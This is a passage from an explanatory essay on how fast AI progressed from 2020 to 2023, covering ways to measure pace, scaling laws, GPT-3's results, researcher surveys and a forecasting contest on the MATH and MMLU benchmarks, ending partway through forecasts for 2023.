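# How fast AI progressed from 2020 to 2023, and what it meant for five-year forecasts

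## Three ways to measure the pace of AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) advanced quickly between 2020 and 2023. In May 2020 the American company OpenAI presented GPT-3, a program that could continue almost any passage of text in plausible prose. Such systems were then so rare that each new one was notable, but by the end of 2023 new ones came out every week. During those years, researchers, companies and governments tried to judge how fast the field was moving and where it would be in five years. Enough time has now passed to check many of their answers.

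"Pace" has at least three meanings in those arguments. It can mean the release rate, which is the number of new models of a stated kind released in a given period. It can mean how much the best model improves over that period. It can also mean perceived speed, which is how fast the field seems to be moving to people who work in it or read about it. People switch between these meanings without noticing, even though the pace often differs depending on which one they use.

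### Models, compute and benchmarks

A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Training repeatedly adjusts a large set of numbers in the model, called parameters, until the model's output fits a body of data. A language model trains on text, which the developer first splits into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models, a good rule-of-thumb estimate is six operations per parameter per token, two to produce the model's prediction and four to work out the corrections. The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI models. *Records*, part of its documentation, uses the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, as an example. The model has 70 billion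 parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Meta reported 1.72 million chip-hours, which gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. The two estimates agree well because Meta published the details. Many developers do not, so Epoch AI grades its estimates. The best should be right within a factor of 3, the middling ones within 10, and the speculative ones within 30.

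A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to score their models. MMLU, for instance, is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and HumanEval is a set of short programming problems. The frontier is the best performance that any known model has reached by a given date.

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it can hardly separate a good model from a better one. According to Epoch AI, this tends to happen within one to three years. It notes that OpenAI's o3 scored 93% on MMLU and o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval.

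Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the idea into a calculation. They take the five best scores on a benchmark and estimate the random error in each from the number of questions. They use the square root of that number so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. They divide the gap between first and fifth place by the combined error, call the result R, and compute an index, exp(−R²), that runs from 0 to 1. For example, a benchmark with 10,000 questions counts as having 100. If its top five scores run from 92% down to 90%, the gap is two points, the combined error is about four, and the index is 0.78, which is high. If fifth place is at 80%, the index falls to about 0.002. Nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks in the study showed saturation, and older benchmarks showed it more often.

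Five models that all scored around 30% would also produce a high index, even though none had mastered the test. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and they concede that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation in practice. The difference matters for judging pace because flat scores near the top of a benchmark mean that a harder test is needed, while flat scores at 30% may mean that the models have stopped improving.

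### Ten releases or one

Suppose the best model scores 60% on some benchmark at the end of January. In February, ten companies each release a model, and the best of these scores 59%. In March, one company releases one model, which scores 75%.

| Month | New models | Best new score | Frontier at month's end | Change in frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 10 | 59% | 60% | 0 points |
| March | 1 | 75% | 75% | +15 points |

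By release rate, February was a boom and March a slump. By the frontier, nothing happened in February. (Something did happen, of course: ten more companies could now build a nearly leading model, which matters for prices and for who has access. But the best performance did not move.)

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), it led the group's Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, for about a year. Dozens of models came out in that time without overtaking it. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks and smaller jumps each time. A tally of record-breaking models is therefore a kind of release rate, because it counts improvements without measuring their size.

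The release rate can also distort a measurement of the frontier. Suppose a laboratory's best internal model improves by two points every month. If the laboratory releases once a year, the public frontier stays flat for twelve months and then jumps 24 points, trailing the internal model by 12 points on average. If it switches to monthly releases, the average lag shrinks to one point. The public frontier therefore gains about 11 extra points during the switch, although the laboratory is improving no faster than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) guarded against this by joining each record to the next with a sloping line instead of a flat step, which in this example recovers the true rate of two points a month. Its main conclusions held with either method.

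### Deciding which models to count

A release rate depends on what one counts. In *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2020) counted papers and found that researchers posted more than three AI preprints an hour in 2019, 148 times the rate of 1994. This count is a fair measure of how busy the field had become, but it doesn't measure how useful the papers were.

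Epoch AI tries to count models that mattered. Under the criteria in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it has over 5,000 citations;
- its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater;
- it has over one million monthly active users;
- it was the best existing model at some task of genuine interest, normally shown on a recognised benchmark;
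- it has equivalent historical significance;
- Epoch AI's staff judge it at least as notable as the rest.

A benchmark counts as recognised if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. About 30% of the models in the database are labelled notable.

These rules make it harder to measure a rate. Citations take years to build up, so the number of models counted for a recent year can keep growing long after the year ends. The cost threshold rises once the most expensive model passes $100 million, because 1% of that model's cost is then more than $1 million. Less prominent models may enter the database months late, and coverage before 2010 is sparse, so part of any long upward curve reflects better record-keeping. Epoch AI also states the citation rule inconsistently, giving the threshold as 1,000 on its main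 data page.

Two other sets in the database select models by training compute alone. The "frontier" set holds models that ranked in the top 10 by training compute when they were released. (The *Records* page gives the top five; Epoch AI's *Changelog* mentions a clarification of the rule in May 2025 but gives no number.) The compute needed to qualify rises over time, so a training run that made the list in 2020 would fall far short now. The "large-scale" set holds every model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, a fixed threshold that some regulations also use. Llama 2, released in 2023, used about eight times that much compute. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, a thousand times the threshold, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026 as reported by Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog.

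As chips get cheaper, more developers pass the fixed compute threshold for the large-scale set, so its count can rise even in a year when the leaders do nothing new. A model enters the frontier set only if it was trained with enough compute to displace an earlier top-10 model. Both sets measure compute rather than performance, despite the name "frontier", so a bad model could still qualify if its developer used enough compute.

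### How fast it feels

Perceived speed is the hardest of the three to measure, and researchers mostly rely on surveys. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked which area of AI each respondent had worked in longest, and whether the second half of their time there had seen more progress than the first. The median respondent had spent five years in the area and so compared two periods of two and a half years, while someone with twenty years there would have compared two decades. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as progress.

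The frequency of releases also affects how fast progress seems. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, some users found it only marginally better than what they already had. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) attributes this to more frequent releases. GPT-5 was a major leap over GPT-4, but people had already seen most of the improvement in the models released between them. A 15-point gain can feel like a slowdown when it comes in five three-point steps instead of all at once, even if it arrives sooner.

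Epoch AI also tried to measure perceived progress between GPT generations, using benchmarks that were widely cited at the time and that the older model did badly on. This choice probably tracks what people were paying attention to. But the older model's low scores guarantee plenty of room for improvement, so the size of the gains should be discounted somewhat.

### When steady growth looks like acceleration

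AI progress can be fast without speeding up, and whether it sped up can depend on the scale of the chart. On a linear scale, equal distances represent equal differences, so 100 is as far from 200 as 200 is from 300. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so 100 is as far from 200 as 200 is from 400.

A quantity that grows by a constant fraction g each year equals x₀(1 + g)ᵗ after t years, where x₀ is its starting value. It curves upward on a linear scale. Its logarithm is log x₀ + t·log(1 + g), which is a straight line, so constant percentage growth is steady on a logarithmic scale. Growth accelerates on that scale only if g rises, which means the doubling time shrinks. At 100% growth a year the doubling time is one year, and at 200% it is about seven and a half months.

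| Yearly values | On a linear scale | On a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 200, 300, 400 | steady | slowing |
| 100, 200, 400, 800 | accelerating | steady |
| 100, 200, 600, 2,400 | accelerating | accelerating |

Only the bottom row counts as acceleration by both standards. People using different standards could sincerely disagree about whether the middle row shows progress speeding up.

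The same AI progress can look steady on one measure and accelerating on another. The evaluation organisation METR reports a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain on its Capabilities Index corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. If that relation holds and the index rises by ten points every year, its chart is a straight line. Over the same three years, a time horizon of 15 minutes grows to one hour, then four hours, then sixteen, so on a linear chart it rises much more in the last year than in the first two combined. When Epoch AI tested for acceleration, it took the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting any curves, so that a constant doubling time would count as steady.

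Percentage scores have a different problem, because they cannot go above 100. Suppose successive models score 50%, 75%, 90% and then just over 96%. Progress appears to slow when measured in points, with gains shrinking from 25 to 15 to 6, but the ratio of right answers to wrong ones triples each time, from 1 to 3 to 9 to 27. Epoch AI builds its index on curves of roughly this kind, and holds that a ten-point jump on the index should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That depends on the shape of curve its analysts assume, and there is no independent unit of capability to check it against. Anyone claiming acceleration therefore needs to specify a quantity and a scale, preferably before seeing which choice shows the most dramatic change.

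### What can now be checked

A five-year forecast is a dated statement about what will have happened five years later, precise enough for someone else to check. It may give the probability of an event by a fixed year, the year by which an event reaches a fixed probability, or a range for a quantity such as a benchmark score. In the 2023 survey, the combined answers gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to build a payment-processing site from scratch by 2028. "Able" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do this in less than a year if it chose to. Even with that definition, whoever scores the forecast will have to use some judgment.

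As of December 2026, five-year forecasts from 2020 and nearly all of those from 2021 have reached their target dates. Those from 2022 and 2023 will reach theirs in 2027 and 2028. Much of the later material can already be checked, though the amount varies, because forecasters also considered nearer dates and some of the events have already happened. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gathered predictions from 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes when the institute scored them, and the next set resolves in 2030.

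Forecasts that are settled early are a biased sample. A prediction that something will happen by 2028 can come true in 2026, but it cannot fail before the end of 2028. Scoring only the settled forecasts counts the events that came quickly and leaves out those that are late or will never come, which makes the forecasters look more cautious than they were. The least biased evidence comes from questions whose deadlines have passed, whether or not the event happened.

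## GPT-3 and expectations in 2020 and 2021

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports what AI researchers expected shortly before GPT-3. The team contacted all 2,652 authors who had published at the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences. One in five replied, and 296 gave usable forecasts. Most answered in September or October 2019. A technical error had left some questions out for part of the sample, so the team sent those people a corrected version in March 2020, two months before GPT-3.

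The survey's main question was when human-level machine intelligence would exist, defined as machines collectively doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Some respondents gave the probability that it would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. Others gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and took the median of the curves' parameters. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2034, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2107.

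The 2060 date depended partly on how the question was framed. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years gave earlier forecasts than those who were given years and asked for probabilities. Their expected waits were 43% shorter. Zhang and colleagues report 57%, but the coefficient behind that figure applies to the logarithm of the wait and converts to waits 57% as long. The team also resurveyed people who had answered a similar survey in 2016. The median forecast of the 49 it could match moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change could be chance.

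Respondents also forecast some nearer milestones. The table gives the date by which the combined forecast gave each milestone a 50% chance of happening, with decimals for parts of a year.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Beat professional game testers at all Atari games | 2033.7 | 2024.3 |
| Write a college history essay that earns high grades | 2025.3 | 2026.9 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2031.4 | 2028.3 |
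| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2059.9 | 2030.6 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2058.8 | 2034.1 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2056.0 | 2044.1 |

Forecast dates moved earlier for 13 of the 18 milestones that appeared in both surveys, in some cases by decades. The 2016 survey asked when each milestone would be feasible, while the 2019 survey asked when someone would achieve it and make it public. The 2019 question sets a harder test, so the earlier dates suggest that researchers had changed their minds, although each date rests on only about 36 forecasts and the statistical tests give different results for how much had changed. Oddly, the date for human-level machine intelligence barely moved from the 2058 that the same method gives for the 2016 survey. People who expected the milestones early also did not tend to expect human-level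 machine intelligence early. Researchers seem to have revised their forecasts for particular tasks without making a similar change to their long-range forecast.

### The scaling laws of January 2020

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) measured how language models improved with size. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and recorded the loss of each.

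Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Each token in a test passage is scored by the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, and the loss is the average of these scores. A model that typically gives the correct token a 10% chance has a loss of about 2.3, and one that always gave it a 100% chance would have a loss of zero.

When data and training time were plentiful, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N through a power law:

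L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076, where N₀ is about 8.8 × 10¹³.

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, the formula gives a loss of 2.30. Making the model ten times larger multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, which brings it to 1.93. The probability the model typically assigns to the right token rises from 10% to about 14%. The next tenfold increase reduces the remaining loss by 16% again, and halving the loss requires a model about 9,000 times larger.

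By most standards this is a poor return. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, makes the same point about small exponents and warns that a scaling law is a local fit to data that may have a different slope elsewhere. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of their range, but they stopped at 1.5 billion parameters, so applying the formula to a model a hundred times larger meant extrapolating the trend.

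Still, the law made the gain from more compute predictable, and Kaplan and colleagues used it to recommend how to divide compute between model size and data. With ten times the compute, they would make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this advice directly to the development of very large models such as GPT-3. In 2022, however, DeepMind's Chinchilla study concluded that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan's team did not count the parameters that represent vocabulary and word position, while DeepMind's did. Developers in 2020 and 2021 probably built models that were too large for their data, but they were right that more compute would lower the loss.

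### GPT-3 and few-shot learning

OpenAI tested the extrapolation within months. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier language model that used all its parameters on every token and over a hundred times more than GPT-2. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, using 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or about six operations per parameter per token. The power law held for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight bend.

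The scaling laws had predicted the lower loss, but they had not described the paper's main subject, which was the model's ability to pick up a task from examples. The usual method at the time was fine-tuning, in which a developer collected thousands of labelled examples of one task and adjusted the model's parameters to fit them, then repeated the process for the next task. In few-shot learning, the user instead puts worked examples, typically 10 to 100, into the text the model will continue. For translation, this text might contain English sentences, each followed by its French version, and end with an untranslated English sentence. The model continues the pattern, and its parameters do not change. One-shot learning uses a single example, and zero-shot learning uses only an instruction.

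GPT-3's few-shot scores ranged from records to blind guessing.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | supply the last word of a passage | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| TriviaQA | answer trivia questions | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| SuperGLUE | eight language-understanding tasks | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| WiC (part of SuperGLUE) | tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4% | 76.1% |

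The TriviaQA result is impressive because the previous best model had been fine-tuned on the task and could look up documents, while GPT-3 relied on what it had learned in training. On WiC, where random guessing would score 50%, Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the task and none worked well.

For a forecaster, GPT-3's most interesting results were in arithmetic. The second-largest model in the study, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right about half the time and scored less than 10% on anything harder. The full GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80% of the three-digit ones. It had probably not memorised the answers, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test. The loss fell smoothly between those two sizes, and nothing in its curve showed that the larger model would be able to add three-digit numbers.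 Someone who trusted the scaling laws completely in January 2020 could have predicted GPT-3's loss fairly well but would still have had little idea what it could do.

The paper also tested whether people could tell GPT-3's writing from a journalist's. About 80 Americans took a quiz that mixed real news articles of around 200 words with articles GPT-3 had written for the same headlines. They identified GPT-3's articles with 52% accuracy, barely better than chance. When the articles came from a deliberately bad model, accuracy was 86%. The test used short articles and ordinary readers, who were not allowed to check the facts. Checking would have helped because GPT-3 had no access to the events it was describing.

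### "Just a bigger GPT-2"

Some readers were unimpressed. nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger and enthusiastic user of GPT-2, posted a critique within days titled "GPT-3: a disappointing paper", calling the new model "just a bigger GPT-2". Commenters replied that the post dwelt on side issues, such as how many different example counts the paper had tested. nostalgebraist asked them what they thought the paper's main significance was.

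The critique was largely right on the facts, since Brown and colleagues say they used GPT-2's architecture with one modification. The disagreement was over whether GPT-3 being "just bigger" was a shortcoming or a discovery. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen, another pseudonymous writer, argued that it was a discovery, because a simple network trained to predict enough varied data keeps gaining general abilities as it grows, without researchers needing a new idea for each one. Branwen urged people to read GPT-3's output, because benchmark charts gave little sense of what working with it was like.

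LAMBADA shows how hard it was to settle the matter with benchmarks. Earlier in 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues had used it to argue that scaling was running out, since doubling the size of the best model had recently gained only 1.5 points. GPT-3 then beat the record by 18 points, which looks like a clean refutation. But only eight of those points came when GPT-3 worked without examples. The rest came from presenting the test as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with several examples, and in that format even a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters beat the old record, which belonged to a model with 17 billion. Much of the gain therefore came from a better way of asking. Then again, the same format cost the smallest model almost 20 points, so the better way of asking only helped models that were large enough to use it. (A bug had also let some test passages into GPT-3's training data,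 and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues found that its LAMBADA score was nearly the same on uncontaminated passages.)

Opinion shifted during 2020. In October, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report of the meeting, participants found it remarkable that merely adding parameters and data had produced such abilities, and several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. The participants included OpenAI staff, so they were not a neutral sample. Forecasters also began to project further ahead. Ajeya Cotra circulated a long report on AI timelines in 2020. In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year account of the future up to 2026, and a forecasting contest collected predictions of benchmark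 scores.

### Branwen's review two years later

Branwen returned to the argument in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022). By then several companies had built models like GPT-3, and Branwen reported that the scaling curves had not bent. According to the review, opinion reversed completely, from scoffing at the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 to dismissing its result as obvious by 2022. This may well be how the change felt, but Branwen was a party to the dispute and cites only one post, by nostalgebraist, as an example of the early consensus.

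The review also made predictions for the next two years, and Branwen later added notes on how they had turned out. These notes are self-assessments, but they are not especially lenient.

- **Held up:** Branwen expected large gains from having models write out their reasoning and from training them on their own best answers, and noted in 2025 that these gains had still not run out. Branwen also judges it "largely true" that deep learning took over much of the work on tables of data.
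- **Did not hold up, or not yet:** Branwen expected the largest vision models to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a model. The 2025 note calls this unproven and says that researchers had abandoned the question. Models that keep learning while in use had good support in research, but developers were not using them in practice.
- **Wrong:** Branwen expected the big companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and its rivals rushed to follow. Branwen calls this the review's most important wrong prediction.

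The central claim, that larger models trained on more data would keep getting better, was correct. Branwen's big mistake was about how often new models would be released, not how capable the best ones would be.

### From GPT-3 to Gopher

Between May 2020 and the end of 2021, major developments were still few enough to list individually. The dates below are those of the first paper or public announcement.

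| Date | Development | What it could newly do | Days since previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Perform many language tasks from a few examples, without retraining | – |
| 30 November 2020 | AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind) | Predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments | 186 |
| 5 January 2021 | DALL-E and CLIP (OpenAI) | Draw a picture from a written description (DALL-E); sort pictures into categories given only in words (CLIP) | 36 |
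| 7 July 2021 | Codex (OpenAI) | Write short working programs from a description in English | 183 |
| 8 December 2021 | Gopher (DeepMind) | Answer questions on specialist subjects much better than earlier language models, with smaller gains in mathematics and logic | 154 |

The four gaps span 559 days, so they average 140 days, or between four and five months. The median is 169 days, about five and a half months. Someone following the field would have seen a development of this size two or three times a year.

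The gaps between these releases depend partly on which dates one chooses. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), an annual survey of the field from Stanford University, dates OpenAI's unveiling of GPT-3 to July 2020, which shortens the gap between GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 from six months to between four and five. If one dates AlphaFold 2 by its full paper in *Nature*, in July 2021, it comes a week after Codex and leaves a gap of more than seven months between GPT-3 and DALL-E.

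The choice of entries matters more. The average gap is the length of the period divided by the number of gaps, so adding or removing an entry changes it, but changing the date of one in the middle does not.

| Who might choose the list | Entries | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Someone interested only in models of text and code | GPT-3, Codex, Gopher | 280 days |
| Someone interested in the best-known results | The five dates above | 140 days |
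| Someone interested in research methods as well | The five, plus diffusion models (June 2020), Switch Transformer (January 2021), and LaMDA and MUM (May 2021) | 80 days |

All three lists are defensible, but the longest average gap is three and a half times the shortest. The items added in the last row are all Branwen's examples or close to them. Hindsight also affects what goes on a list, as diffusion models show. These models generate an image by removing noise step by step. Branwen dates their arrival to June 2020 and says nobody had expected them to become the dominant way of generating images. Someone making a list at the end of 2020 could easily have left them out, but by 2023 they would probably have been near the top. A list made later can therefore show a faster pace for the same months, much as late citations raise Epoch AI's count of notable models for past years.

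The 2019 survey allows a different kind of count because its list of milestones was fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues counted how many had been reached by 1 January 2022. The forecasts implied an expected total of 1.65, and anything from zero to four would have been unsurprising. One milestone had been reached, in March 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on the full set of Atari games about four years before the survey's median date. By this count, progress was about as fast as researchers had expected.

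None of the developments from GPT-3 to Gopher counted towards that total, in some cases because nobody had run the test. For example, Zhang and colleagues thought the latest language models might already be able to write the history essay, but knew of no one who had tried them. AlphaFold 2 and DALL-E could not have counted, because the survey had no milestone for predicting a protein's shape or drawing a picture from a description.

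## Benchmark forecasts that failed within a year

Benchmark scores are easier to check than the milestones in the 2019 survey because developers publish the scores. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. He wrote about the forecasts that August in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*, a post on his blog, Bounded Regret. By the following summer, it was clear that two of the four were far too low.

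### The contest

Steinhardt's research group ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accurate predictions. Four of its six questions were about AI capability and two were about geopolitics. For each benchmark, forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score any eligible model would reach by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The contest closed at the end of September 2021.

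Hypermind typically pays forecasters by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people earn the most, on average, by reporting what they really believe. The sums were small. In his first review of the results, *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt gives a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. Divided among four dates and 60 to 70 people, that is about $20 per person per date. Later dates paid more, so forecasts for June 2022, the first date, earned less than $20 on average.

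Two of the benchmarks tested vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a model recognises what happens in short videos, and the contest's version of CIFAR-10 tests whether it can classify small pictures altered to fool it. The other two, MATH and MMLU, tested language models, and Steinhardt had helped to create both.

MATH has 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. In one problem, Tom has one red marble, one green, one blue and three identical yellow ones, and the model must work out how many different pairs he could pick. He could pick one pair of yellows or six pairs of two different colours, so the answer is 7. The problems are not multiple choice, and only the final answer is graded.

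*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reports a test in which six university students each had an hour to solve 20 of the dataset's problems without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. The best model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 with extra training in mathematics, got 6.9%. GPT-3, given a few examples, got 5.2%.

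Making models larger seemed to help very little. GPT-2's score on the MATH benchmark rose from 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters to 6.9% with 1.5 billion, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, which gives the paper's estimate of 10³⁵ parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that large gains would need new algorithms.

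MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects. In one high-school mathematics question, the model must count the numbers in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, choosing from 75, 76 (the correct answer), 22 and 23. A professional law question describes a salesman who drives past a no-trespassing sign and is injured by an explosive buried in the driveway. The model must decide whether he can recover damages from the owner, and why.

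Random guessing gives 25% on MMLU, and online workers without special training got 34.5%. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) estimated that experts in each subject would average about 89.8%, though some of the figures behind that estimate were guesses. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and UnifiedQA, a much smaller model fine-tuned to answer questions, scored 48.9%.

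### The results in June 2022

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Best score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| CIFAR-10, altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. According to a retrospective on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20% on MATH by then. They forecast 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, so the best model came within two points of the 2025 forecast three years early.

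Progress was slower than forecast only on the benchmark of pictures altered to trick models. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying, since resistance to such tricks is a safety property and the other three benchmarks measure capability. But this was only one benchmark, and the result was within the range that forecasters had considered possible.

The MMLU forecast failed first. DeepMind's Gopher scored 60.0% in December 2021, about ten weeks after the contest closed and more than six months before the date forecasters were asked about. DeepMind's Chinchilla raised the record to 67.5% in March 2022.

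Forecasters predicted that the best score on MATH would be 12.7% on 30 June 2022. Google published Minerva, which scored 50.3%, that same day, and Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. Until then, the best published score was 6.9%, so the forecast would have looked too optimistic if Google had waited a day. It would still have underestimated what models could do. When Google's researchers tested davinci-002, OpenAI's latest publicly available model, it scored 19.1%.

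### How Minerva reached 50%

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google built Minerva from PaLM, a general language model it had already trained in three sizes, by changing how the model was trained and used.

The team trained PaLM models further on technical text. It collected 38.5 billion tokens, mostly from scientific preprints and web pages containing mathematics. Its program for gathering web text kept formulas, which such programs often remove along with a page's formatting code, so the model saw equations such as E = mc² in full. The largest model trained on 26 billion of these tokens, about 3% of the amount used in PaLM's original training.

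The researchers gave the model four worked solutions as few-shot examples, so it wrote out its own steps before giving an answer. This is called chain-of-thought prompting. Each step becomes part of the text the model continues, so the model can build on intermediate results instead of producing the answer at once.

With majority voting, the largest model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, with some randomness so that they differed, and a program chose the most common final answer. Suppose 22 of the 64 solutions to the marble problem give the correct answer, 7, and the other 42 are split among 6, 8, 9, 10 and 12, with at most 10 for each. A single attempt is right about a third of the time, but the vote picks 7. Voting works because correct solutions agree while mistakes tend to vary, so it fails when many solutions make the same mistake.

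The gains on MATH were large at every size.

| | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| Minerva, one solution | 14.1% | 27.6% | 33.6% |
| Minerva, majority vote | 25.4% | 43.4% | 50.3% |

At the largest size, technical training added about 25 points and voting about 17, though the split depends partly on the order, since voting might have added a different amount to plain PaLM. The benefit of written-out reasoning, or chain-of-thought prompting, is harder to isolate because PaLM's 8.8% appears to include it already. It was probably essential, since it had raised PaLM's score by about 40 points on GSM8k, a set of easier word problems.

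Even the smallest Minerva beat both the 12.7% forecast and the largest PaLM with a single solution per problem, and with voting it passed the 20% that forecasters had thought very unlikely. It had about a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, and by the six-operations rule, its general and technical training together took roughly a sixth of GPT-3's compute. Developers had enough compute to train such a model in 2020, so a lack of compute does not explain why MATH scores had stayed low.

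Lewkowycz and colleagues also checked whether Minerva had memorised the answers. They took the 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model solved with the most agreement among its sampled answers, searched the mathematical web pages in its training data for them, and found none. They then reworded 20 problems or changed the numbers, and accuracy did not consistently fall. After reading a sample of solutions by hand, they estimated that 8% of the correct answers overall, and 30% on the hardest problems, came from bad reasoning. Excluding that 8% would leave Minerva's score at about 46%.

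### What forecasters could have known

The value of technical training was already visible in August 2021. In the MATH paper, Hendrycks and colleagues had given a model with 0.1 billion parameters extra training on millions of exercises. It scored 5.4%, slightly better than a version of GPT-3 that had 130 times as many parameters but had not done the exercises. Both scores were so low that the comparison gave little idea of how much a large model would gain. However, adding text from a mathematics question-and-answer site to the exercises slightly lowered the score.

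The early evidence on written-out reasoning was misleading. When Hendrycks and colleagues had their best model write a full solution before answering, its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that early mistakes were causing later ones, and that the method might help once models made fewer mistakes. They were right, but a forecaster would have had to trust this guess over the measured result. The papers on written-out reasoning that Minerva's developers cite came out between late 2021 and early 2022, after the contest had closed.

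Majority voting falls in between. OpenAI's Codex paper, published a month before the contest, had already shown that sampling many solutions and filtering them helps, but the voting method Google used came from a 2022 paper. A well-informed forecaster could therefore have named most of the ingredients in August 2021, but could not have known that they would work so well together or that someone would combine them by the following June.

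### Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023

After the first results, Steinhardt encouraged machine-learning researchers to publish their own forecasts. In July 2022, he spent an hour with his research group forecasting the MATH and MMLU records for 30 June 2023, and he explained the reasoning in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*.

The group forecast the record score on MATH in several ways. The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month since the benchmark appeared, and continuing at that rate would bring it to 85%. But on other benchmarks, slower gains had usually followed a large early jump, so the group also assumed 60% of the earlier rate, which gave 71%.

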